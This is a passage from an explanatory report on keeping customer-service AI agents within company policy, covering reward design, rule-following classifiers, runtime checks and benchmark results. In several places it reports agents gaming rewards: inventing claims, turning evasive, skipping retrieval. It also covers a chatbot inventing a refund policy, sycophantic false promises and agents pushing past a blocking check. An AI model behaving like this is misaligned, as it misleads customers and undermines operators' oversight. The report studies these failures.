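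With an outcome reward, an agent that issues a wrong refund fails even if its tone is polite. Such rewards can also teach an agent to look for facts that decide a case. If a simulated customer has a doctor's certificate but mentions it only when asked, the agent must ask to pass the check.

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a case when all eight attempts fail, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all eight 92 percent of the time. The advantages are also zero when every attempt succeeds, but further training on that case is then unnecessary.

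### A support agent rewarded claim by claim

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* provides the most detailed evidence from a live business. A team at T-Tech trained an agent to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays bonuses for inviting friends. The agent's reward came largely from an AI judge, GPT-5.5, which compared answers with evidence and rules. This kind of reward falls between a preference reward and a purely programmatic check.

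The team had thousands of replies from human support staff but could not treat them as correct answers for the agent to copy. An AI checker split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each claim in the agent's knowledge base and the customer records the agent could access. It found full support for 74.8 percent of the claims. About half of the others depended on missing or incomplete customer records, and the rest on rules or procedures missing from the knowledge base. Editors used these findings to extend the knowledge base, for example by adding that a status can take 96 hours to update.

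The team made the verified claims part of the reward. Precision, $p$, measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports the claims in its answer. Coverage, $c$, measures how much of the verified content of the staff reply the answer conveys. An agent rewarded only for coverage answered fully but made up claims freely, and rewarding only precision made the agent evasive. The team combined the two in the harmonic mean $F_1 = 2pc/(p+c)$, which is high only when both are high.

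Agents trained on $F_1$ nearly stopped consulting the knowledge base, so the team added a retrieval bonus of $0.2\,pq$, where $q$ is the share of relevant sections that the agent looked up. It then added a "rulebook gate", a multiplier based on a judge's score $g$ for compliance with the service rules:

$$R = \min\big(1,\; F_1 + 0.2\,pq\big) \times (0.4 + 0.6\,g)$$

Suppose a customer who accepted a friend's invitation asks about her bonus. Two possible answers both have $p = 0.9$, $c = 0.6$ and $q = 1$. Each has an $F_1$ of 0.72, and the reward bonus adds 0.18, for a total reward of 0.90. The first answer follows every rule, so $g = 1$ and it keeps the 0.90. The second also reveals the friend's bonus, which the agent can see but must not disclose to her. If the judge sets $g = 0$, the second answer's reward falls to 0.36.

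The gate penalises violations but does not exclude them. A complete and fully supported answer that scores zero for compliance still earns 0.40, slightly more than the 0.38 for a compliant answer with perfect precision that covers only a tenth of the verified claims.

The deployed agent learned from a later formula:

$$R = \min\big(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c_{\text{eff}}) + 0.2\,pq\big) \times \big(0.4 + 0.6\,(1 - v)\big) \times w$$

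Here $c_{\text{eff}}$ is coverage, normally capped by how well the answer meets the customer's need; $v$ is the severity of violations; and $w$ penalises overlong or malformed attempts. Severity is mainly a weighted sum of ten checks, which the team derived from professional assessors' comments on 674 answers. Breaking a mandatory rule adds 0.5 to $v$. If both example answers meet the customer's need and $w = 1$, the compliant one now earns 0.83 and the other 0.58.

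The team compared the rewards on 500 past conversations that the bank's old bot had passed to staff. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged a text answer as a hallucination if it contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. A separate judge decided whether the agent's response addressed the customer's need.

| Training reward | Text answers flagged (%) | Customer's need addressed (%) | Cases answered in text (%) |
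|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage of verified claims only | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| $F_1$ of both | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| $F_1$ with retrieval bonus | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 |
| The same with rulebook gate | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 |
| Precision-led formula with gate | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 |
| Precision-led formula with weighted checks | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 |
| The same with length and format penalties (deployed) | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

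The model, the method and the task stayed the same, so the table is strong evidence that the reward determines much of the error. Replacing the general gate with specific checks reduced flagged answers by a third, even though the new formula penalises a single breach less severely than a gate score of zero did.

Better instructions reduced hallucinations far less than GRPO did. An automated search through 50 sets of instructions lowered the untrained Qwen3.6-27B's hallucination rate from 68.6 to 58.6 percent, while GRPO lowered it to 8.6 percent. The search was modest and optimised $F_1$, not the final reward, so a better prompt may well exist. GPT-5.5 reached 17.5 percent without training on the task, which suggests that much of Qwen's original error came from its being a weaker model. Training Qwen to imitate filtered GPT-5.5 transcripts lowered its rate to 13.6 percent.

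GRPO reduced some kinds of error more than others. Compared with the imitation-trained agent, it cut the share of answers using outside knowledge from 6.0 to 0.8 percent and the share breaking a rule from 12.2 to 6.3 percent, but the share distorting the evidence fell only from 10.2 to 8.0 percent. In a constructed example of distortion from the study, an agent reads that a status is updated within 96 hours and tells the customer that her bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Better search would not fix such errors. When the team replaced the agent's search results with exactly the right passages, its hallucination rate on the affected conversations fell only from 8.3 to 8.2 percent.

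T-Tech next ran an eight-day randomised trial, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The old bot, which followed a hand-built dialogue tree, closed 63.3 percent of conversations without a human, while the new agent closed 80.8 percent. Staff time per customer fell by 30.4 percent, and fewer customers came back within 48 hours. Assessors found at least one error in 9.3 percent of the new agent's reviewed interactions, against 25.9 percent for the bot. They found critical errors in 0.7 percent of a separate sample. The trial compared whole systems, so the improvement includes the effects of a new knowledge base and new tools. In the first weeks after launch, assessors recorded errors in 12 percent of 13,615 consultations.

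An earlier nine-day trial tested a version of the agent that had learned to match the structure and tone of exemplary staff replies. A judge calibrated on human choices, using the staff reply as a guide, preferred its answers to the final agent's in 74 percent of comparisons that were not ties. With real customers, however, this version closed fewer conversations without staff than the final agent (78.6 against 84.4 percent) and made more critical errors (2.8 against 0.9 percent). Using this result to argue for better training means accepting a central point made by critics of RLHF, that judged preference can favour the worse agent. The final reward also still depended on human feedback, which the assessors gave by naming specific errors.

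### Results on other business tasks

Other studies have found gains in scores on simulated business work after similar training, including the retail gain that Chang and colleagues measured. In *CRMWeaver*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a simulated customer-service environment based on Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. They first trained it to imitate correct transcripts from GPT-4.1, then applied a variant of GRPO that uses only groups containing both successes and failures. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on the answer and one-tenth on its format.

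In tests in a separate, larger environment with 19 kinds of task, the model's average score rose from 19.9 to 55.6 on business-to-business tasks and from 20.3 to 57.1 on consumer tasks, about level with the much larger models of the time. Most of the gain came from imitation. Leaving out reinforcement learning lowered the final scores by 6.4 and 8.6 points, and a memory of solved tasks added one or two points.

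The trained model was weaker on policy compliance than its average suggests. It led every competitor on database questions, with about 73 percent on both sets, but scored only 27.3 and 31.3 percent on policy compliance tasks, where the best larger models exceeded 40 percent. Its practice questions came largely from linked records, statistics and knowledge articles. A company that wants compliance probably has to train for it specifically.

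Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly in *Harness-S* because they applied GRPO directly to a base model and used a program to check whether each task had succeeded. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.9 to 49.0 percent, so it still failed about half of the tasks. On DBBench, a set of database tasks, its success rate rose from 56.9 to 64.0 percent.

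When every attempt at a case fails, their system retries it with prompts, tools or execution rules altered to help with that type of failure, and trains the model on the new attempts. The model then has to work without the extra support. This produced substantially better results than GRPO alone, so training can still improve a model on cases where it initially fails every attempt.

### Training a model on the text of the rules

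Outcome rewards indicate whether a model acted correctly, but the model has to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rule directly, which OpenAI used to teach safety rules to its o-series reasoning models. According to OpenAI, ordinary RLHF uses the written rules only to produce training labels, so the model has to reconstruct the rules from examples.

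The procedure starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Developers put the relevant rules into its instructions, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each request. A reward model, also given the rules, filters these outputs. The developers then delete the rules from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the filtered examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score the answers.

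Once trained, Larkfield's agent would recall the 72-hour limit and compare it with the departure time before deciding. OpenAI found that its o1 model resisted malicious requests better than GPT-4o and other models of the time, and refused fewer harmless ones. It also found that the training generalised well to unfamiliar safety situations. The safety rules used in that training concern matters such as illicit advice and change far less often than a refund deadline.

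Later work has varied the method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines training a weaker model on the reasoning of a stronger one. Larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers on the training prompts, so the choice of teacher matters. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) instead has the model deliberate over a specification when it is used.

### Errors that a check misses

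All of these methods need some way to recognise a correct result. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes programs, people and AI judges applying task-specific criteria to evidence such as files and database records. In one test it cites, a message counts as sent only if the phone's database contains it. A refund amount is just as easy to check. It is harder to check whether an explanation misled a customer, and a program can't tell whether a doctor's certificate is genuine without access to reliable records.

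AI judges let developers reward a wider range of behaviour, but they also introduce errors. T-Tech compared its hallucination judge with human reviews of 1,025 answers and found that the judge had missed 103 substantive errors. GPT-5.5 scored the agent's answers both during training and in the offline test, so an error it tends to overlook can survive the first and go undetected in the second. Three other AI judges also ranked the final agent above the imitation-trained one, though the rates they gave it ranged from 1.5 to 9.5 percent. The reviews by human assessors provide firmer evidence.

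A reward can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. The untrained Qwen model addressed the customer's need in 89.0 percent of the offline cases, the imitation-trained agent in 80.4 percent and the final GRPO agent in 71.5 percent. Some of the untrained model's apparent helpfulness was invention, since most of its answers contained flagged content. But an answer that doesn't address the customer's need is still an error, even if it is well supported. In live use, the GRPO agent closed slightly more conversations without staff than the imitation-trained one (84.4 against 82.2 percent). The offline decline therefore didn't create more work for staff, although a closed conversation doesn't always mean that the customer's problem was solved.

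### New settings and new rules

Training may also teach a behaviour that appears only in situations resembling the practice cases. Wang and Xu (2026), in *ALLOCBENCH*, tested this by having a model decide when to use a limited budget. The model sees 60 items of eight kinds, one at a time, and may claim only three kinds. Claiming a kind earns one point for the current item and one for each later item of that kind, so a model does better to wait until a kind has appeared more than once.

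After a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on a version with coloured balls, the share of its claims that fell on the first item of a kind dropped from 74 percent to 6 percent. The improvement persisted when the balls were replaced with coins or arrows. It disappeared when the items were mathematical problems, with the trained and untrained models claiming on the first item of a kind at statistically indistinguishable rates, even though the decision was the same and the model did not have to solve the problems.

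Wang and Xu tried such training only once, with a small model and one kind of practice game, and they do not claim that broader training would fail. CRMWeaver's gains in a separate environment show that some skills transfer. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent that learned refund rules in simulated chats may struggle to apply them to emails or group bookings. The obvious remedy is more varied practice, and a company can check whether it worked by testing the agent on formats left out of training.

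A rule change is harder to handle when the model has learned the rule itself. Larkfield's checking program can be edited in minutes on 1 June, but the model keeps applying the May rule until it is retrained. Suppose it now gets 99 percent of changed-rule cases wrong, as in the earlier example of strong optimisation on May labels. With eight attempts per case, only about one case in thirteen will produce a success that GRPO can learn from. The more thoroughly the model learned the May rule, the more slowly its retraining starts. Including the new policy text in the prompt during retraining may raise the initial success rate.

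The retraining itself can be substantial. T-Tech's final run used 40 rounds of 256 prompts with eight attempts each, so its judges had to score about 82,000 attempts. Updating one rule would probably take fewer attempts, but each update would also require retesting the unchanged rules.

T-Tech's agent avoids part of this problem because it looks up many rules in a knowledge base. Rewarding the agent for claims that agree with retrieved evidence teaches it a skill that remains useful when the evidence changes. The service rules in its instructions can also change, but some of the ten checks and the verified staff claims reflect the rules at the time of training. The team monitored the agent for about five weeks and did not establish how it would handle new product rules over a longer period. When policies change, this kind of training works best if it has taught the agent to follow whatever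 rules it is given, which requires the company to keep the current rules outside the model.

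## The view that company rules belong outside the model's weights

If a company has to keep its current rules outside the model anyway, it may not need to train them into the model. On this view, training should supply general skills such as reading, asking questions and using tools, while the refund deadline stays in a document that Larkfield's staff can edit. The change on 1 June then takes one edit and no new labels, and staff can use the edit log to check which rule applied on any given day.

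People who take this view disagree about how to apply the rules to the agent's actions. Some give the model the rules as text and rely on it to follow them. Others write the rules as software that can stop a wrong action regardless of what the model concludes. Text can express any rule a person can write down, including one that calls for judgement, but the model may misread it. Software applies a rule the same way every time, but only to facts it can obtain and actions that pass through it.

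### Rules supplied as text

The simplest method is to put the whole policy in the model's instructions. Larkfield replaces the May text with the June text, and the next conversation begins under the new rule. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a more targeted version that adds guidance to the descriptions of individual tools. Larkfield's refund rule would then appear in the description of the refund tool.

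A company with a longer policy can keep it in a searchable collection and let the agent retrieve passages as needed, but the agent may search for the wrong thing. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, has a banking section with about 700 policy documents and no business rules in the initial instructions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, report that the best models had until then solved about 25 percent of the banking tasks in a single attempt, and only about 40 percent when the instructions contained the essential documents. On those figures, perfect search would have removed about a fifth of the failures.

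When the agent reads a rule can also matter. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, studied agents that do command-line work, such as setting up a server. They looked for points at which earlier attempts had gone wrong and wrote a short instruction for each. Software then watched the agent's actions and inserted the matching instruction whenever the agent reached one of these points. For instance, an agent that had started a server and was about to finish was told to restart it so that it would keep running after the session closed. Two of the rules blocked a command instead of inserting an instruction.

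On the 14 tasks where the rules applied, the agent succeeded in 61 percent of attempts with the rules and 39 percent without them. With generic review advice at the same moments, it succeeded in 36 percent, so the interruption alone did not help. The 25-point gap between the real and generic text is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 46 points. Across the 87 tasks run from the benchmark, the share solved in both of two attempts rose by 3 to 9 points for three models. The rules addressed only failures in work the agent could already do, and the tasks involved no customers. Still, Larkfield could easily copy the technique by showing its agent the 72-hour rule just before a refund instead of twenty messages earlier.

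### Rules that an agent writes for itself

An agent could also write such notes from its own mistakes. Tablan and colleagues tested this on the banking tasks with models whose weights stayed fixed. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule, of the form "when this happens, do that", into a memory it could search later. In one version of the experiment, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The control agent could search the same policy documents but kept no notes.

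Each agent attempted all 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without memory, 10.3 percent when it learned from verdicts and 17.0 percent when it learned from corrections. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 percent with corrections. It solved 26 tasks on the first attempt, before it had notes on them, and 48 on the fourth. Each model also improved when it used the other's notes, and Mistral Large did better with Sonnet's (28.9 percent) than with its own.

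The conditions were favourable because the agent repeated the same tasks, with some variation in what the simulated customer said, and the feedback was always right. A correction contained the exact actions for a task the agent would soon repeat. Tablan and colleagues also ran each version only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. They argue that the agent did more than store answers, because a different model could use its notes, but they did not test it on new kinds of task. An old rule can also stay in memory after the policy has changed.

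Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, tested rules on new tasks in text-based games, using two 7-billion-parameter models with fixed weights. Eight human-written rules of 15 to 38 words, one for each type of game, raised the success rate from 15.6 to 20.6 percent.

The models then derived rules from records of their own attempts at training games. Rules based on step-by-step records scored 1.9 points lower than the original instructions, and rules based on comparing two actions from the same situation scored 1.25 points lower. A longer automated search scored 1.25 points higher. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Ray and Goyal examined 32 of the derived rules by hand and found seven sound strategies, nine rules that were too general, and sixteen that were shortcuts, wrong or malformed.

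The people who wrote the rules had an advantage, because they knew the type of game and made sure that the agent received the matching rule. The result still shows that small models can follow a good rule more easily than they can produce one. It also fits the banking results, where a trusted source supplied the right answer and the same situation came back. Larkfield's staff already know the 72-hour rule, so they have little reason to let an agent infer it from failed refunds. Notes that an agent writes for itself are more promising for practical knowledge that no policy contains, such as which record shows that the airline itself cancelled a flight.

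### Models trained to apply any policy

A developer can also train a model to apply whichever rules it receives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely available models of this kind, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, such as a message or a whole conversation, and returns a classification and its reasoning. A traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so a change of policy requires retraining.

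The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The training still relies on human judgment, but it teaches the model to apply a written policy, and the policy can change afterwards. OpenAI says it can now update its safety policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing.

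Later models try to reduce the time spent on reasoning. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model at the bank Capital One to judge a message against a list of policies and to reason only about the policies it predicts will be difficult. The training reward for a verdict is highest when reasoning corrects a mistake the model would otherwise have made, and lowest when reasoning makes a correct verdict wrong. On policies left out of training, the model scored 88.2 on F1, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, compared with 86.7 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at its best setting. Reasoning about every policy gave the same score but took 11.6 seconds on average instead of 7.5. *LPG* (2026) instead replaces long written reasoning with a few steps in the model's internal representations.

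These models classify content and do not handle customers. Larkfield could use one to compare each draft reply with the June policy before the customer sees it. That could catch a false promise of a refund, which a check on payments would miss. However, the developers tested the models mainly on harmful content, so the results are weak evidence of their accuracy on refund rules.

### A refund request passes through an external check

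In a version of the earlier Larkfield example, the customer cancels a €400 ticket 66 hours before departure. The agent again counts three days and calls the refund tool with the booking number and the amount. Software between the agent and the payment system holds the call.

The software next looks up the facts. It takes the departure time from the booking and the time of cancellation from the message log, ignores the agent's own count, and finds a difference of 66 hours. It also looks for a verified doctor's certificate and finds none. It then evaluates the rule:

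$$\text{allow} = (h \ge 72 \;\lor\; m)\;\land\;(a \le 1000 \;\lor\; e)$$

Here $h$ is the number of hours before departure, $m$ is true if an employee has verified a doctor's certificate, $a$ is the amount in euros, and $e$ is true if an employee has approved the refund. The symbols $\lor$ and $\land$ mean "or" and "and". The amount is below the limit, but $h$ is too small and $m$ is false, so the result is false.

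The software returns the call to the agent with the reason, so no money moves. The agent can then offer a travel credit or ask why the customer is cancelling. If she sends a certificate and an employee verifies it, $m$ becomes true and the same call goes through. On 1 June, Larkfield only had to change 24 to 72 in the formula.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates much of the work of writing such checks. A language model reads the policy and proposes rules, and ordinary software then repairs or rejects defective ones before any take effect. The finished check accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, not from the agent's claims. Some rules are preconditions, which block an action until a condition holds, and others are prohibitions, which block an action while a condition holds. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the action but a prohibition allows it.

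They tested the system on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a 26-billion-parameter agent. The share of record-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent on retail tasks. A more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation puts the airline baseline at 36.8 percent, but the reduction is still large. The agent's success over repeated attempts at airline tasks also improved.

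### Guiding a whole procedure

A check on individual actions can come too late. In the earlier example, the agent might tell the customer in hospital that no refund is possible, without asking why she is cancelling. It would then have made a mistake before calling any tool, and if she gave up, the check would never run.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *PolicyGuide* that even a guard that never misjudges can guarantee the correct procedure only if it runs before every possible first departure from that procedure takes effect. A guard that runs only on record-changing calls meets this condition only if every possible first departure is such a call.

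PolicyGuide therefore follows the whole conversation. Before deployment, a language model converts the policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility, obtaining consent and making the change. Whenever the customer writes, a second model, the verifier, reads the conversation and the tool results. It finds the first unfinished step in each open request and sends the agent an instruction for what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the code removes the tool call and runs the verifier again.

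The code does this only once per customer message, so the call goes through if the agent immediately repeats it. PolicyGuide stores the rules and progress outside the acting model, but another language model decides whether each step is complete.

Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguided agent and with two guards that check single actions. ToolGuard checks them with code, while PolicyGuard uses a language model that reads the conversation. GPT-5.4 was the agent in every setup and also the judge in PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide. The table gives pass^4, the percentage of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

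| Guard | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 59.6 | 19.3 |
| ToolGuard (single actions, code) | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard (single actions, language model) | 58.0 | 60.5 | 20.2 |
| PolicyGuide (whole procedure, language model) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |

The large gain is in telecom, where the agent must follow long sequences of diagnosis, instruction and verification. The retail gains are not statistically significant. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the airline agent, PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard both scored 78 percent, compared with 72 percent for the unguided agent.

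The airline tasks also show that a guard on single actions can prevent forbidden changes without helping the agent complete permitted ones. PolicyGuard raised pass^4 from 75 to 100 percent on tasks where the agent had to prevent a forbidden change. On tasks where the agent had to carry out a permitted change, pass^4 was 19.2 percent with either ToolGuard or PolicyGuard, the same as with no guard. PolicyGuide raised it to 34.6 percent.

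Putting the graph in the agent's instructions, without the verifier or the stored position, did not help it complete permitted changes more often in any of the three areas. On a subset of 40 retail tasks, it lowered overall pass^4 from 57.5 to 35.0 percent. This agent therefore needs something outside it to track its progress, in addition to well-organised instructions.

The telecom result may depend on which model simulates the customer. *Think Before You Act* (2026), an IBM-led study of a different guard, also found large telecom gains when GPT-4.1 played the customer, as it did in the PolicyGuide tests. The gains disappeared when another model played the customer. PolicyGuide needs to be tested with a different customer model before a company can count on gains of this size with real customers.

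### The case for a runtime contract

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, make the broadest case for enforcement in software. They argue that RLHF and similar training alone cannot make an agent safe once it can change records and send messages. Like other critics of preference training, they point to the gap between the learned reward and what people want, adding that a model can exploit this gap unnoticed. People can game formal rules too, but Ng, Han and colleagues argue that the resulting violations are visible and that a developer can fix them within hours.

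The proposed contract has two parts. The preventive part blocks a wrong action before it happens, as in the refund example. The evidential part prevents a task from being marked complete until the record contains proof that does not depend on the agent's own account. Larkfield's system, for example, would close a refund case only after the payment system had returned a receipt for the right amount. The receipt is "hard" evidence because a program can verify it against an outside source, whereas the agent's explanation is "soft" evidence.

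Requiring evidence for the model's statements can catch errors that a check on payments misses. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline responsible. The chatbot caused the loss without issuing a refund. If the system had required each statement about refunds to cite an existing policy page, it could have caught the false policy before the customer relied on it.

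As evidence, Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models. They judged that a working set of runtime controls could have prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. These are their own judgments about what would have happened, and many of the incidents do not concern business rules. The survey also does not count the legitimate actions the controls would have blocked. The survey is good evidence for adding controls, but it does not measure how many errors they would remove in a particular company.

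Their claim that rule failures are visible also holds better for rules that block too much, which soon produce complaints, than for rules that let too much through. The second kind of failure can go unnoticed, as when a NOMOS prohibition is missing a fact it depends on. Larkfield would therefore have to audit approved refunds as well as refused ones.

### Text can be misread

A model can have the right policy and still apply it wrongly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and asked them to name every rule each conversation broke. GPT-5.5 found the exact set in 54.0 percent of cases when the policy had about 16 independent rules. With about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions, the figure was 35.3 percent, and when the policy used invented concepts, it was 12.9 percent. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6, 2.0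 and 0.2 percent in the same three settings.

A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. Larkfield's agent might make this mistake if a customer wrote that she felt sick about missing her trip.

The test is stricter than most refund decisions, because the average case contains about six violations and the model has to find them all. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context, GPT-5.5's score on policies with exceptions rose from 35.3 to 51.5 percent, and gpt-oss-safeguard's rose from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. Companies that rely on text should therefore keep it short and relevant to the decision. Software is better for numerical deadlines, because it can check them without interpreting the policy.

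### Judgement and missing facts

Many rules cannot be reduced to comparing numbers. For example, a rule that allows refunds in "exceptional circumstances" does not define a condition that a program can compute.

One reply is to divide the checks between code and a model, as the system in *Think Before You Act* does. Code checks what the records can establish, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. The system treats an answer as "no" only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5 percent or less. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on 50 airline tasks rose from 50 to 72 percent. Code alone reached 68 percent and the questions alone about 57, so most of the gain came from facts that a program could check. Each figure comes from one attempt per task, so differences of a few points mean little.

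Dividing the work doesn't help with a requirement that nobody has turned into a question. Of 101 wrong calls in a development set, 42 failed none of the compiled questions, because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request. For example, if a customer has two eligible bookings, an agent can cancel the wrong one without breaking any refund rule.

When a task has no checkable standard, Ng and colleagues would check only the actions that follow from it and send to a person any that cannot safely be repeated. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* describes such a step, in which the system pauses for approval before a sensitive tool call. This is sensible for disputed certificates, but if most cases need an employee, the company saves little by using an agent.

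### Legitimate requests that a check blocks

A wrong rule in a check can block correct work. In one draft by the language model in NOMOS, the instruction to authenticate customers first became a ban on all tools until authentication was complete, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could continue. In an early telecom version, an instruction to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. That rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that the agent had handled successfully.

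Yu and colleagues found both defects before deployment. Their software compares each proposed rule with the list of tools, which exposed the authentication problem. On airline tasks, this step repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules. They also replay the finished rules over old conversations to find any that would have blocked successful work, which revealed the payment problem. The replay is useful and takes few resources, but it needs care after a policy change. If Larkfield replayed its June rule over conversations from May, the rule would block many refunds that were correct at the time but should now be refused.

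Another safeguard is to let the agent override the check. The system in *Think Before You Act* sends a proposed record change back to the agent at most twice and then lets the next proposal through, so a faulty check cannot block the agent indefinitely. But an agent that keeps proposing a wrong refund can also complete it. Larkfield would do better to refer repeated refusals to an employee, at least for large amounts. Some checks are too inaccurate to use even with such safeguards. For airline tasks, the same study switched off its check on transfers to human staff because it had flagged 26 percent of transfers in conversations that the agent otherwise handled correctly.

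### The work of maintaining checks

When a policy changes, every copy of the rule needs an update. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives an example in which three teams maintain separate checks and only two teams adopt a new threshold. If this happened at Larkfield, the agent's instructions might give the limit as 72 hours while the payment check still used 24. The paper proposes writing the rule once and generating all the checks from that source.

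Automatic generation still requires human work. For NOMOS, people must first define the conditions that rules may use, such as whether a ticket is in basic economy, and the program that evaluates each one. Changing a deadline then takes little effort, but a new kind of exception may need a new condition. Ng and colleagues describe writing the evidence requirements for a task as work done only once, which is too optimistic for a company whose policies change often. Even so, editing a check usually takes less work than finding outdated preference labels and retraining a model.

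Running costs vary far more. A NOMOS check takes microseconds and calls no language model. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $400,000 a year for an airline handling a million cancellations. A company could limit this cost by using code for simple refunds and reserving the verifier for long procedures.

### What the model still has to do

When rules are supplied as text, the model carries out nearly every step of applying them. It must find the relevant passage, notice exceptions, obtain the missing facts, do the arithmetic and choose the right action. Software can take over the arithmetic and the final decision on a refund, but it cannot approve a refund that the model never proposes, so the model still has to understand the request, ask about illness and pick the right booking.

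The agent must also respond sensibly when a check sends back its call. In the NOMOS retail test, the number of rule-compliant record changes rose from 423 without the check to 542 with it, which suggests that the agent often corrected itself. In the airline test, it fell slightly, from 119 to 113. That may be right where the agent should have refused the request, but it also fits the PolicyGuide finding that guards on single actions did not help the agent complete permitted changes.

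Training, including preference training, therefore still matters. Preference training can help an agent explain a refusal clearly and politely, but it can also make the agent too willing to agree. When a check blocks a refund and the customer objects, a sycophantic agent cannot issue the refund but can still promise it, and the airline may have to honour that promise.

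## How much error remains when the correct rule is available

Supplying the current policy removes the errors that come from a missing or outdated rule. If agents still fail often after that, a company needs a more capable model, external checks or both, in addition to better documents. Several research groups have measured these remaining failures by giving agents simulated cases, working tools and correct rules, and checking how each case ended. At the end of 2026, the best-scoring agents still failed about half of the tasks in the two hardest sets and less than a fifth in the easier ones.

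### Scoring an agent by the final database

Many of the figures come from τ-bench and its successors. Each task has a database, tools that read and change it, a company policy, and private instructions for a customer played by a language model. The task's writers also record a target, the state in which correct handling would leave the database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the actual database with the target. For the banking tasks, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, define the score in a form equivalent to

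$$r = \mathbf{1}\{D_{\text{final}} = D_{\text{target}}\} \times \mathbf{1}\{C_{\text{required}} \subseteq C_{\text{made}}\}$$

where $D_{\text{final}}$ and $D_{\text{target}}$ are the two database states, $C_{\text{made}}$ is the set of tool calls the agent made, and $C_{\text{required}}$ is the set it had to make. Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong field or missing call brings the whole score to zero.

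Suppose a Larkfield customer who cancels is due a credit, not a refund. An agent that issues the credit but also cancels her return flight scores 0. An agent that promises her a refund and then issues the credit scores 1, because the promise isn't recorded in the database. The method misses such errors, but it needs no rater or AI judge and gives the same result every time.

### Scores from 2024 to December 2026

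When *τ-Bench* appeared in 2024 with retail and airline tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of them. *τ²-bench* added telecom tasks in 2025, in which the customer can also operate tools. Leading models now routinely exceed 80 percent on single attempts in all three areas, according to *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, which develops the tests.

Banking is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 banking tasks built around 698 documents. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. The agent can learn about 51 of the tools only from the documents, so it may be unable to act if it misses the right page.

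When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. Sierra later measured 37.4 percent for GPT-5.5, which solved 20.6 percent of the tasks in all four attempts. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* results page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, with 51.3 percent, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best agent's failure rate fell from about three-quarters to about half in nine months, though some of the improvement may come from better search tools, since the testers did not all use the same set-up. The speed of the improvement is evidence against treating any of these failure rates as a fixed limit of language models.

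### Giving the agent exactly the right documents

A banking score reflects both failures to find a rule and failures to apply it. Shi and colleagues separated the two by changing what they gave the agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in a single attempt at a high reasoning level.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
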